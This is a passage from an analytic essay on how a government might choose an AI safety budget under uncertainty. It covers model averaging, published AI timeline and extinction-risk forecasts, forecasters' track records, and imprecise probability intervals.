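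Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80 percent range runs from 3 to 100 years. He thinks a policymaker who understood such a distribution might fairly sum it up as having no idea when transformative AI will arrive. That summary understates how much information the distribution contains, but he thinks it misleads people less than a single date would.

The government can still get a single probability from the distribution. Ord puts about 20 percent on arrival within five years and 50 percent on arrival within twelve, his median. A straight line between those points gives about 41 percent for ten years, which favours Large over Modest by a fraction of a unit.

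Only that one number matters in the safety-budget example, but the breadth of the distribution matters when a plan depends on several dates. Kokotajlo's distribution, for instance, implies a 28 percent chance that AI arrives during the current US presidential term, 35 percent during the next, 13 percent during the one after that and 24 percent later. Someone who planned only for the likeliest term would be wrong about two times in three. The whole distribution also shows how much a slow project could lose if AI comes early, which is why Ord wants plans for both early and late arrival.

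Disagreement is a good reason to avoid a narrow range, but it doesn't show which broad range to use. Spreading credence evenly over the next 20 years makes *p* 50 percent, spreading it over 100 years makes *p* 10 percent, and spreading it over 10,000 years makes *p* 0.1 percent. The last range is the broadest and seems the humblest, but it amounts to a very confident prediction that transformative AI won't arrive this decade. Ord avoids this by using the experts' forecasts, so his *p* depends on which experts he counts and how much trust they deserve.

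### Averaging over models

Someone who is agnostic about existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, can use the same approach to estimate its size. They could reason from humanity's survival so far, defer to specialists, or judge the arguments about each danger directly. If they don't know which method is best, they can divide their credence among the three.

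Suppose someone gives 90 percent of the weight to a method that puts the risk at 0.1 percent, and 10 percent to one that puts it at 10 percent. The average is about 1.1 percent, roughly eleven times the lower estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the method they trust less. To dismiss the danger, they would have to be almost certain that every method giving a high estimate is wrong. This is a good argument against complacency, and it still holds if there is an objection to any one method. But the result is very sensitive to the smaller weight. If that weight falls from 10 percent to 5, the estimated risk falls to about 0.6 percent.

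Credences about which probability is right are called second-order probabilities. In a single choice, only the average probability they imply matters, even though they seem to record how unsure a person is. For example, if the government gives even odds to two models of AI progress, and *p* is 0.1 in one and 0.6 in the other, it will make the same choice as if it had simply set *p* at 0.35.

| | Expected loss at *p* = 0.1 | Expected loss at *p* = 0.6 | Average of the two | Expected loss at *p* = 0.35 |
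|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 60 | 35 | 35 |
| Modest | 15 | 50 | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| Large | 24 | 44 | 34 | 34 |

The last two columns match because each expected loss is a fixed cost plus a multiple of *p*, so averaging the losses gives the same result as averaging the probabilities first. A government unsure which model is right therefore acts like one that is sure the chance is 0.35, and both choose Modest. But Modest isn't the best budget under either model, since the government should wait if the first is right and fund the Large programme if the second is right.

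The two governments differ when they can learn something. If the torn government could find out which model was right before setting its budget, it would choose Wait or Large accordingly, and its expected loss would fall from 32.5 to 27. The other government has nothing to find out. Alexander's coins differ in the same way. After one toss lands heads, the chance of heads on the next is still 1/2 for a coin known to be fair, but by Laplace's rule it is 2/3 for a coin that could have any bias. So a single distribution can represent how much a person knows, through how it changes with new evidence.

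Averaging the models into a single broad distribution gives decision-makers no reason to prefer known odds in a one-off bet, though many of Ellsberg's players did prefer them. Smooth ambiguity aversion, a rule that penalises options on which the models disagree, would give decision-makers a reason, but it requires giving up the simple average.

### What is left when an argument fails

People often assume that losing confidence in a forecast should move them towards 50 percent. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show what should happen instead. An expert's calculation gives the probability of an event on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. Let *X* be the event and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. The full probability is then

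P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Their example is a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, but still far below one half.

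Doubt about an argument therefore moves a person's credence towards what they would believe without it, which is their prior unless the argument's failure is itself informative. Suppose an adviser has an argument that puts *p* at 0.6 and comes to think it has only an even chance of being sound. If her prior is 0.05, her new credence is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05, or about 0.33, which favours Modest. If she fell back on 0.5 instead, it would be 0.55, which favours Large. Doubt about a sceptic's argument would raise *p* if the sceptic's figure was below the prior.

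It is also unsafe to keep the old estimate and widen the range around it, because the estimate itself may be biased. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, makes this point in an invented dialogue about forecasts that use biology to estimate how much computing AGI will need. One such estimate added up all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. A character suggests that any error is equally likely in either direction, so the figure can stay as the midpoint of a wider range. Yudkowsky answers that the figure was predictably too high, because engineers who learn anything about designing minds will need less computation than blind evolution did.

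Ord and colleagues say that the probability of the event if the argument fails is usually even harder to estimate than the chance of a flaw in the argument. Once the adviser doubts her argument, she needs an estimate of the first probability, and the formula doesn't provide one.

### Where the weights come from

Averaging over models always yields a recommendation, but somebody must choose the weights. Davidson chose them by intuition and said so. A person with no idea which weights to use would naturally weight every model equally, which is the principle of indifference again, applied to models instead of dates. With equal weights, the models that give *p* as 0.1 and 0.6 average to 0.35. If the second model comes in two versions that both give 0.6, and the government counts them separately, the average rises to 0.43 and Large becomes the best budget. If the first comes in two versions instead,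 the average falls to 0.27, where Wait and Modest tie.

Evidence can correct bad weights, but for AI it has done so slowly. One of Davidson's calculations started with equal weights on first-year chances of 1/100 and 1/1000. After 64 years of failure, the weights had shifted only to 39 percent and 61 percent respectively, so the initial choice still accounted for much of the answer.

Averaging also can't remove a mistake that all the models share. Yudkowsky criticized a 2020 Open Philanthropy report on these grounds, writing that "doing a fundamentally wrong thing in several different ways will not save you." The report used biology to estimate AGI's computing needs in several ways, then combined the results into a wide distribution with a median of 2050. He thought every estimate rested on the same bad comparison between brains and machines.

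*Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a later online debate, includes a defence of the biological method as a bad way of predicting AI timelines that is still better than any other people have tried. The defender thought that someone with only vague opinions could reasonably change them a lot in response to even a shaky argument. Another participant replied that shaky arguments will turn up for any date, right or wrong, so hearing one shouldn't change anyone's opinion much. They disagreed about how much weight the best available model deserves when it may still be a poor one, and a rule for averaging models can't settle that.

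The government doesn't need exact weights. With the two models above, Modest is best whenever the weight on the 0.6 model is between one third and 60 percent, so a rough judgement that both models are credible would be enough. But that is still a judgement about AI, and a government that has no idea which model is right has no grounds for placing the weight inside that range.

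## How much do published forecasts tell us?

A government with no view of its own about AI could adopt one from the forecasts that researchers, professional forecasters and AI companies publish. If these forecasts agreed closely enough, or if some forecasters had clearly earned more trust than others, the government could fill in *p* without choosing weights itself.

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, moved its forecast dates sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI good enough to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

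The main reason was a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7.

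Less than three months earlier, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had hardly changed and that they were "somewhat more confident" because they had better evidence. Even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. The group concluded that the model had gone wrong somewhere, although events that unlikely do sometimes happen. A government that had adopted the August distribution would have relied on one that was too narrow.

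Other forecasters moved less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below one half, and suspected that many people were correcting for evidence they should have taken into account months earlier. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in October that AGI was two to three years away, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon compress six years of progress into two. The median estimate was 20 percent among specialists in AI forecasting and 8 percent among superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions on general questions.

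### Tasks, occupations and what a panel will say

Even large surveys give results that depend heavily on the wording of the questions. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task. Half the participants named the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of this, and the other half gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each of 1,714 responses and averaged the curves, which gave a 50 percent chance by 2047.

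The same survey asked when all labour could be automated, and the 50 percent point was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation too. The labour date should therefore be no later than the task date, but it was 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues say the gap exists because full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. But AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* describes both questions as being about when automation becomes feasible, which leaves deployment out. The 2022 survey had an even larger gap, with 2060 for tasks and 2164 for labour.

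Pooling the answers to the two questions gives a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. This is a fairer summary than either median, but averaging hides the contradiction between the two sets of answers. The medians also moved in a single year, by 13 years for tasks and 48 for labour.

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public since 2025 in a project called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported that experts expected much faster progress than the public did. Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and where they didn't, experts tended to expect more progress. Forecasts did not differ systematically between computer scientists, economists, and people in industry and policy.

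In one of the first results, the institute described several scenarios for AI in 2030 and reported a 23 percent probability for the "rapid" one. Critics, including a forum writer known as titotal, pointed out that the experts had been asked a different question. According to the corrected text under *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will say that the state of AI in 2030 most closely matches the rapid scenario.

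Two experts can give the same forecast but hold different beliefs. One might be certain that AI in 2030 will fall between two scenarios, and expect 23 percent of the panel to pick the faster one. Another might think rapid progress has a 23 percent chance and that everyone would recognise it. Both would answer 23, but only the second answer is the probability the expert assigns to rapid progress, which a government could multiply by its losses to calculate an expected loss.

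The panel's 2026 question about AGI is easier to interpret, though it too depends on what panelists will say. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute's account of a survey in April and May, counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that they will agree by 2039 and a 50 percent chance by 2050. Multiplying the two answers gives roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039, so the chance within ten years is lower.

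In the same survey, the panel judged how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technologies. On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance to Level 8, a "technology of the century" such as electricity, 24 percent to Level 9, a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture, and 11 percent to Level 10, comparable to the rise of humans. The industrial revolution could plausibly belong to Level 8 or Level 9. The experts' probability of transformative AI by 2040 is therefore 35 percent if only Levels 9 and 10 count as transformative, and 70 percent if Level 8 counts as well.

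The table turns these answers into rough values of *p* for the safety-budget example, with the chances for 2040 spread evenly over the 14 years until then.

| Forecast | Chance within ten years | Best budget |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts: AGI that most panelists recognise | below 20% | Wait |
| LEAP experts: Level 9 or 10 | about 25% | Wait |
| LEAP experts: Level 8, 9 or 10 | about 50% | Large |
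| Lifland and colleagues: AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | well above 35% | Large |

The first three rows come from one panel in one month. They differ partly because the AGI figures are medians and the others are averages, which a few high answers can pull up. But whether to use the second row or the third depends only on what counts as transformative. The median of Ord's distribution, 2038, falls between the panel's AGI forecast and the AI Futures Project's.

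### Who has been right so far?

Track records might show which of these groups to trust. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the pace of progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months tended to take six to eighteen months to happen.

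Todd's own forecasts, made for the LEAP panel in August 2025, were among the misses. He expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. The panel's more recent forecasts were also soon out of date. In spring 2026, experts and superforecasters predicted that by the end of the year AI would have an 80 percent success rate on software tasks that take a human expert about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, METR measured just over three hours for a new Anthropic model.

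The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024 more than a thousand published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of those problems.

Forecasters who expected the fastest progress have erred too, by overestimating it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have much effect on employment or economic output. This matters because transformative AI is defined by changes in the world. A government that corrected only for slow forecasts of test scores might expect the economy to change much too early.

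A good forecasting record in one area may not carry over to another. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the people best known for predicting AI earned their reputation on technical progress, where they could extend steady trends. Their forecasts about politics, international relations and culture have mostly failed, and Nardo expects those areas to matter more and more to how AI turns out. Extending trends helps somewhat in predicting when powerful AI will arrive, but much less in predicting how governments and companies will behave once it exists, and the harm depends largely on their behavior.

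*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91 percent of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of American adults. Some of this gap may reflect better knowledge, since the staff see unreleased systems and use AI intensively. But people who expect AI to change the world are also more likely to join an AI company, so some gap would exist even if working there taught them nothing. Recent results favour the staff's view, though they don't show how much of the gap comes from knowledge.

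### Can anyone forecast extinction?

Forecasts of harm from AI vary far more than forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months estimating dangers to humanity and trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25 to 12 percent. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 percent.

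The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such figures should not be used in public policy. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for existential risk from AI.

Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and the estimate might vary by a fifth or so depending on which group they choose. There is no comparable group of past cases for extinction by AI. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but we can't learn much from these about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

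A reliable theory can substitute for past cases. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid strike large enough to threaten humanity, but they can extrapolate from thousands of smaller strikes and calculate how much energy such a strike would require. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern it, and nobody has a reliable model of either.

That leaves judgement backed by a track record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no ordinary record could show who is good at estimating very rare risks. They imagine two forecasters predicting events whose true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know the true chance of every event, but the second never gives a probability below 1 percent. To be 95 percent sure of seeing in the scores that the first is better, we would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts from each under the logarithmic score, which depends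 on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, we would need about a trillion.

Those figures are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so either can score better just by happening to get easier ones. If both answer the same questions, that luck cancels out, and about a hundred thousand forecasts are enough under the logarithmic score. The two disagree only about events with a true chance below 1 percent, which make up one in a hundred of the total, so about a thousand questions on such events would be enough, a large number but not an unreasonable one. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions from four forecasting platforms, whose forecasts generally matched how often events happened but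 were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

Someone who has correctly judged the odds of a thousand unlikely coups and bankruptcies may still have no particular insight into superintelligent AI. AI forecasts won't settle this either. AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that researchers don't yet know how this performance declines on more unusual ones.

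Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. They argue that people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up AI research or forecasting, and that they see little evidence that could correct their estimates. This is plausible, though nobody has measured the size of the effect. Their second, weaker argument is that the logarithmic score makes it rational for an unsure forecaster to report the high end of the range, because a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. But the score rewards reporting the average. Someone torn evenly between 1 percent and one in a million should report about half a percent, which is close to the high end but not an exaggeration. The government averaged its two models in the same way.

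Narayanan and Kapoor's argument weakens confident low estimates more than they acknowledge. If there are no past cases, no theory and no track record, a figure of 0.01 percent is as unsupported as one of 10 percent. A government that spends nothing on safety because the high figures are guesswork has in effect acted on a low figure. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that the burden of justification falls on the state, which should not restrict people based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This reply has some force against a ban on releasing AI models openly, but much less against funding research, which restricts nobody and which governments routinely do on contested grounds.

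### Talking it over

The institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger to test whether disagreement this wide arose only because the two sides had not heard each other's arguments. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent. The estimates differ by a factor of more than 160. Few people had changed their minds in the 2022 tournament either, although its organisers paid participants for persuading others. Much of the disagreement came from broad differences in worldview that had little to do with AI.

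Some of the gap between experts' and superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk comes from disagreement about when transformative AI will arrive rather than how much harm it would do. When the superforecasters assumed that transformative AI or AGI would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate, to above 1.5 percent. That is within a factor of about two of the experts' median, but the experts had not made the same assumption and would presumably have given a higher figure if they had.

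The estimates may also have been less independent than they look. The tournament's background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5 percent. A critic suggested that experts had stayed close to that figure because they had just seen it.

### How precise a number is worth giving?

In geopolitical forecasting tournaments, rounding good forecasters' probabilities to coarser values made them less accurate. A superforecaster who says 35 percent instead of "about a third" may be conveying real information. This is a reason not to give up numbers just because a subject is uncertain, since international politics is uncertain too.

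AI forecasting only partly shares the conditions of those tournaments. Their questions had clear answers and most were settled fairly soon, so forecasters learned from their errors and organisers could tell who was good. Forecasts of next year's test scores or company revenues meet these conditions, and their decimals are worth keeping. Forecasts of transformative AI within ten years meet them less well. In the online discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one participant gave median dates, then revised them after looking again and admitted that the views "aren't that stable on reflection". Differences of a few percentage points mean little if a second look can erase them. This matters for the safety-budget example, where the thresholds are only 13 points apart.

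The evidence supports a probability of about 15 to 90 percent that transformative AI arrives within ten years. The low end follows from the LEAP panel's answers about AGI. The high end follows from the views of the AI Futures Project, whose members expect AI research to be automated in 2027 and so must think transformative AI is very likely by 2036. The record of the past two years is a good reason to lean towards the upper half of the range, but not to discard the lower half, because the forecasts that proved too slow were mostly about what AI can do, while those about its effect on the economy held up. Both thresholds, 0.27 and 0.40, lie inside the range.

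For harm, the forecasts range from about 0.1 percent to 20 percent, and nothing in the record favours one end over the other. Suppose the 100 units of harm in the example correspond to the AI experts' median of 3 percent, and that harm is proportional to the probability of extinction. At the experts' lower quartile of 0.25 percent, arrival would do about 8 units of harm. The Modest programme would then prevent less than 3 units at a cost of 8, so Wait would be best even if arrival were certain. At the upper quartile of 12 percent, arrival would do 400 units of harm, and Large would be best whenever *p* exceeded 0.10. Across almost the whole range of arrival forecasts, the best budget therefore depends on which expert's forecast of harm is used.

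This calculation depends on the scale, which is arbitrary. A government that thought extinction a hundred times worse would also choose Large at the lower quartile, for any *p* above about 5 percent. The superforecasters seem to have reasoned similarly. Their median probability for extinction was only 0.38 percent, but they agreed with the experts that AI was a priority for additional spending.

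## What does it mean to hold a probability interval?

The government that was undecided between two models of AI progress, one putting *p* at 0.1 and the other at 0.6, weighted them equally and acted on the average, 0.35. The published forecasts give it no better reason to choose those weights. It could instead decline to choose weights and treat every value from 0.1 to 0.6 as open, in which case its opinion about arrival would be a probability interval.

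Philosophers and statisticians build such intervals from a credal set, which contains every probability function that a person's evidence leaves open. Each function gives a precise probability to every event under consideration. An event's lower probability is the lowest that any function in the set gives it, and its upper probability is the highest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have a definite view and together represent what one person believes. If the interval for arrival within ten years is 0.1 to 0.6, the interval for non-arrival must be 0.4 to 0.9, because a member who gives arrival 0.1 gives non-arrival 0.9.

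Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. Every probability function in the set gives red exactly 1/3, while black and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3. Any function that gives black more gives yellow correspondingly less, so "black or yellow" has a probability of exactly 2/3 throughout the set. The separate intervals for black and yellow don't show this, so the set holds more information than a list of intervals does.

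X is at least as likely as Y only if every function in the set gives X at least as much probability as Y. If the functions disagree, the person doesn't think either event is more likely, and doesn't think they are equally likely either. This is true of red and black. It is also true of transformative AI arriving within ten years and a fair coin landing heads, since 0.5 lies inside the interval for arrival. But arrival within ten years is at least as likely as arrival within five, even if the two intervals overlap, because no function can give the shorter period more probability.

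### Bets and new evidence

Ramsey measured a credence by the odds at which someone thinks a bet fair. An interval gives two prices, one for buying a bet and one for selling it. Take a ticket that pays £1 if transformative AI arrives within ten years. Someone with a credence of 0.35 should buy it below 35p and sell it above 35p, so she wants to either buy or sell at every price except 35p. Someone with an interval of 0.1 to 0.6 should buy below 10p and sell above 60p, but may decline to do either at prices in between.

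*How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley 2022) reports a theorem that connects these prices to credal sets. If a person's buying prices never combine into a certain loss, and she accepts any combination of bets that is certain to pay, then her highest buying prices are the lower probabilities of some credal set. The converse also holds, so betting gives lower probabilities the same kind of support it gives ordinary credences, provided nobody forces the person to take one side of every bet.

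When evidence comes in, each function updates by the usual rule, and the new interval runs from the lowest result to the highest. Say an AI system runs a factory for a year without human help, and every function makes this twice as likely if transformative AI is less than ten years away as if it is not. The odds of arrival within ten years then double under each function. At the low end they go from 1:9 to 2:9, which raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.18. At the high end they go from 3:2 to 3:1, which raises it from 0.6 to 0.75. The interval has moved up without getting narrower. The functions could also differ in how much the factory changes the odds, and if it made no difference under some of those at the low end, the lower probability would stay at 0.1.

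### Two coins

The main argument for intervals is that a single probability doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. Someone has watched a coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses and knows it is fair, but she knows nothing about the bias of a second coin. With precise probabilities, she would give heads 1/2 for both. The philosopher James Joyce argues that this hides a difference between the balance of the evidence, which is even for both coins, and its weight, which is considerable for the first and nil for the second. Keynes had made a similar point in 1921, writing that whether new evidence raises or lowers a probability, "we have a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion." A credal set can record the difference by giving the first coin exactly 1/2 and the second an interval that may be as wide as 0 to 1.

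A precise believer can reply that the difference shows up once there is a new toss to learn from, as it did with Alexander's coins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this but points out that it gives her no reason to prefer a bet on the first coin today. So the two-coin argument is strongest for people who think Ellsberg's players are reasonable. Anyone who thinks it is a mistake to prefer known odds can assign 1/2 to both coins without losing anything.

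The philosopher Adam Elga imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. An onlooker judging whether the next object will be toothpaste has no natural list of cases to share the probability among, as she would with the two similar sides of a coin, and 1/2 is no more obvious an answer than 1/5. If she holds a probability interval, she can suspend judgement across a wide range of values. The amount by which the lower probabilities of an event and its opposite fall short of 1 measures how far she does so, and it is always zero for someone with precise probabilities. For the government, the lower probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4, which leaves 0.5 that the evidence doesn't support assigning to either side.

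Philosophers disagree about where the imprecision comes from. Scott Sturgeon holds that an opinion should match the character of its evidence, so fuzzy evidence supports at best a fuzzy opinion. Miriam Schoenfield holds that evidence always supports some precise credence, but that people needn't have one, because their ability to calculate is limited. If Schoenfield is right, a government deciding what to fund should be able to narrow its interval by better analysing the evidence it already has. If Sturgeon is right, it might still need new evidence after years of analysis.

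A wide interval can reflect conflicting evidence as well as scarce evidence. If two equally reliable witnesses report that a coin is biased, one towards heads and the other towards tails, someone who hears both has learned something substantial but may still have a wide interval. Transformative AI is closer to this case than to that of an untested coin, because the thousands of forecasts and decades of data conflict.

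### A dollar on either side

A behavioural test distinguishes a credence of one half from an interval around it. Someone is offered a choice of two free tickets. The first pays $100 if AGI arrives by the end of 2035, and the second pays $100 if it doesn't. If her credence that AGI will arrive by then is exactly 1/2, each ticket is worth $50 to her and she is indifferent between them. Adding a dollar to either prize raises that ticket's value to $50.50, so she should take that one.

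A person whose interval for AGI by 2035 is 0.3 to 0.7 has no preference between the original tickets either, but only because the first ticket is better under some functions in her set and the second is better under others. With the extra dollar, the first ticket is better under functions that give AGI a probability above about 0.498 and worse under those that give it a lower one. Her set still contains many functions of each kind, so she need not prefer the first ticket. Under the function that gives AGI a probability of 0.3, the second ticket is worth $70, so the first prize would have to exceed about $233 before the first ticket was better under every function.

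The test only works on someone who starts without a preference. An extra dollar on the AGI ticket also wouldn't change the choice of a person with a credence of 0.45, but she already prefers the other ticket and would pay up to $10 to swap for it.

A person's choices can be inconsistent with any single credence, though it takes at least two choices to show this. Suppose she takes the plain second ticket over the sweetened first, and on another occasion takes the plain first ticket over the sweetened second. The first choice requires a credence below 0.498 and the second a credence above 0.502, so no single credence fits both if she learned nothing in between. This answers the objection, which some economists and psychologists would raise, that people always pick something when they have to and that whatever they pick shows what they prefer.

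### Must there always be a best guess?

In *Cluelessness*, as part of a wider argument that people trying to improve the far future can't tell whether their actions help, DiGiovanni (2026) disputes the assumption that a rational person always has a best guess. His example is whether pausing AI development would reduce existential risk. Someone who has read the arguments on both sides might say "yes" if pressed, but feel that the answer is arbitrary. DiGiovanni represents this opinion with an illustrative probability interval of 0.45 to 0.65.

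Because the interval includes 0.5, the person doesn't judge a pause more likely to help than not, or less likely, or equally likely. The interval's upper end is slightly further from 0.5 than its lower end, so she would need stronger evidence to conclude that a pause probably wouldn't help than to conclude that it probably would. A little more evidence in favour needn't settle the question. Nearly 34,000 people had signed an open letter calling for a pause, and DiGiovanni thinks that someone who had no verdict then could reasonably still have none at 40,000 signatures.

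A defender of best guesses will say that someone who holds an interval must still act, and that her action will reveal a single probability. DiGiovanni answers that a number given under pressure is not necessarily a belief. People can also choose on other grounds when their estimates of the consequences don't settle the choice, for example by giving more weight to a duty to relieve present suffering.

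The defender also proposes averaging over the interval. DiGiovanni asks where the weights would come from. Equal weights on the final probabilities give the midpoint, 0.55. But the interval came from some rough model of how a pause might prevent a catastrophe, and taking the midpoint of each input to that model could give a different answer. A person with no way to choose between these procedures has only replaced her uncertainty about the probability with uncertainty about how to average.

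DiGiovanni still thinks we can have good reason to reject some credences. In a July 2026 question session, *AMA*, he recommended setting credences much as people with precise credences do, but where picking one distribution among many seems arbitrary, "include them all". Someone torn between 40 and 50 as the median for some quantity would keep both, along with the numbers between them. But between 2030 and 2060 as a median date for AGI, he thinks he has good enough reason to reject 2060, given how fast AI is progressing.

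He also accepts a sharp probability when there is a known symmetry. In an example of Joyce's, someone draws a coin with a grey side and a black side from an urn. For every coin in the urn with a given bias towards grey, there is another with the same bias towards black. She doesn't know which coin she has, but her credence in grey should be exactly 1/2. Bradley distinguishes this from merely having no reason to favour either side. If the evidence shows that grey and black are symmetrical, every function in the set must give them the same probability. If the evidence just gives no reason to favour either, only the set as a whole must stay the same when the labels are swapped, so any function that favours grey has a counterpart that favours black to the same degree. The principle of indifference gives 1/2 in both situations, but the evidence supports that answer only in the first.

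DiGiovanni thinks intervals should widen gradually as precedents become scarcer. Intuitions are only as reliable as the process that produced them, and forecasters of AGI get little feedback on the event itself. He accepts that superforecasters do better than chance on geopolitical questions, but he doesn't accept that this shows how precise anyone can be about events unlike those they have practised on. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that even in politics, the accuracy of expert predictions declined towards chance about five years out.

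This argument supports using an interval better than it supports making the interval very wide. A forced guess can still contain information, and DiGiovanni allows people to treat their own hunches as evidence. A question about the next ten years is also much closer to what forecasters have practised than a question about the distant future.

### Four look-alikes

The spread of expert forecasts is not a credal set. Each expert may hold a single precise credence. If enough people are surveyed, the spread will widen to include someone eccentric, even though the government's evidence about AI has hardly changed. The government's credal set can exclude a forecast that the government has good reason to reject and include a value that no expert named.

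Disagreement among experts can justify using a set of probability estimates instead of their average. Suppose one adviser gives a 1/3 chance that transformative AI arrives within ten years and a 1/3 chance that a safety programme will work, while another gives 2/3 to each. Both consider the two events independent, so they put the chance of both happening at 1/9 and 4/9 respectively. Averaging their estimates gives 1/2 for each event and 5/18 for both, but if the events were independent, the chance of both would be 1/4. The average therefore treats the events as related, which both advisers reject, whereas a set containing their two opinions preserves their agreement that the events are independent.

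A statistical confidence interval instead describes the uncertainty that comes from sampling. If half of 1,714 researchers in a random sample expected AGI by some date, a 95 percent confidence interval for the share of all researchers who expect it would be about 48 to 52 percent. The method produces intervals that contain the true share in 95 percent of samples. A larger survey would narrow the interval by measuring opinion more exactly, even if the researchers knew no more about AGI.

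An 80 percent range of arrival dates, such as Ord's 3 to 100 years, comes from a single distribution. Although Ord's range is wide, the distribution behind it gives one probability, roughly 0.41, of arrival in the next ten years. A credal set would contain many distributions, each with its own 80 percent range.

A probability interval is most easily confused with a distribution over probabilities. A government that treats every value of *p* from 0.1 to 0.6 as equally likely has a distribution, and in a one-off choice it acts on the average, 0.35. It would therefore buy the £1 ticket at 34p and sell it at 36p. A government that holds the interval from 0.1 to 0.6 gives no weights to the values in it, so it can decline to trade at those prices.

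### The government's interval

In the safety-budget example, suppose the government's interval for the probability of transformative AI arriving within ten years is 0.1 to 0.6. The government has to justify each end with evidence, and need not copy the published forecasts, which ran from about 0.15 to 0.9.

Ruling out values below 0.1 requires more evidence than the long record of failure, after which Davidson's central prior gives only about 3 percent for the next decade. The rapid improvement of AI systems since 2021 can provide the additional evidence. Economic evidence keeps the lower end from rising much further. For example, AI has so far had little effect on employment and output, and firms take time to reorganise around a new technology.

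The upper end depends on evidence that AI is speeding up AI research and on the many forecasts that underestimated technical progress. It could stay at 0.6 because the most aggressive scenario predicted faster progress than was measured, and because AI that can automate research may still need years to transform the world. A government that trusted the AI Futures Project more would put the upper end near 0.9. That wouldn't change which budgets are worth considering, since both intervals contain 0.27 and 0.40.

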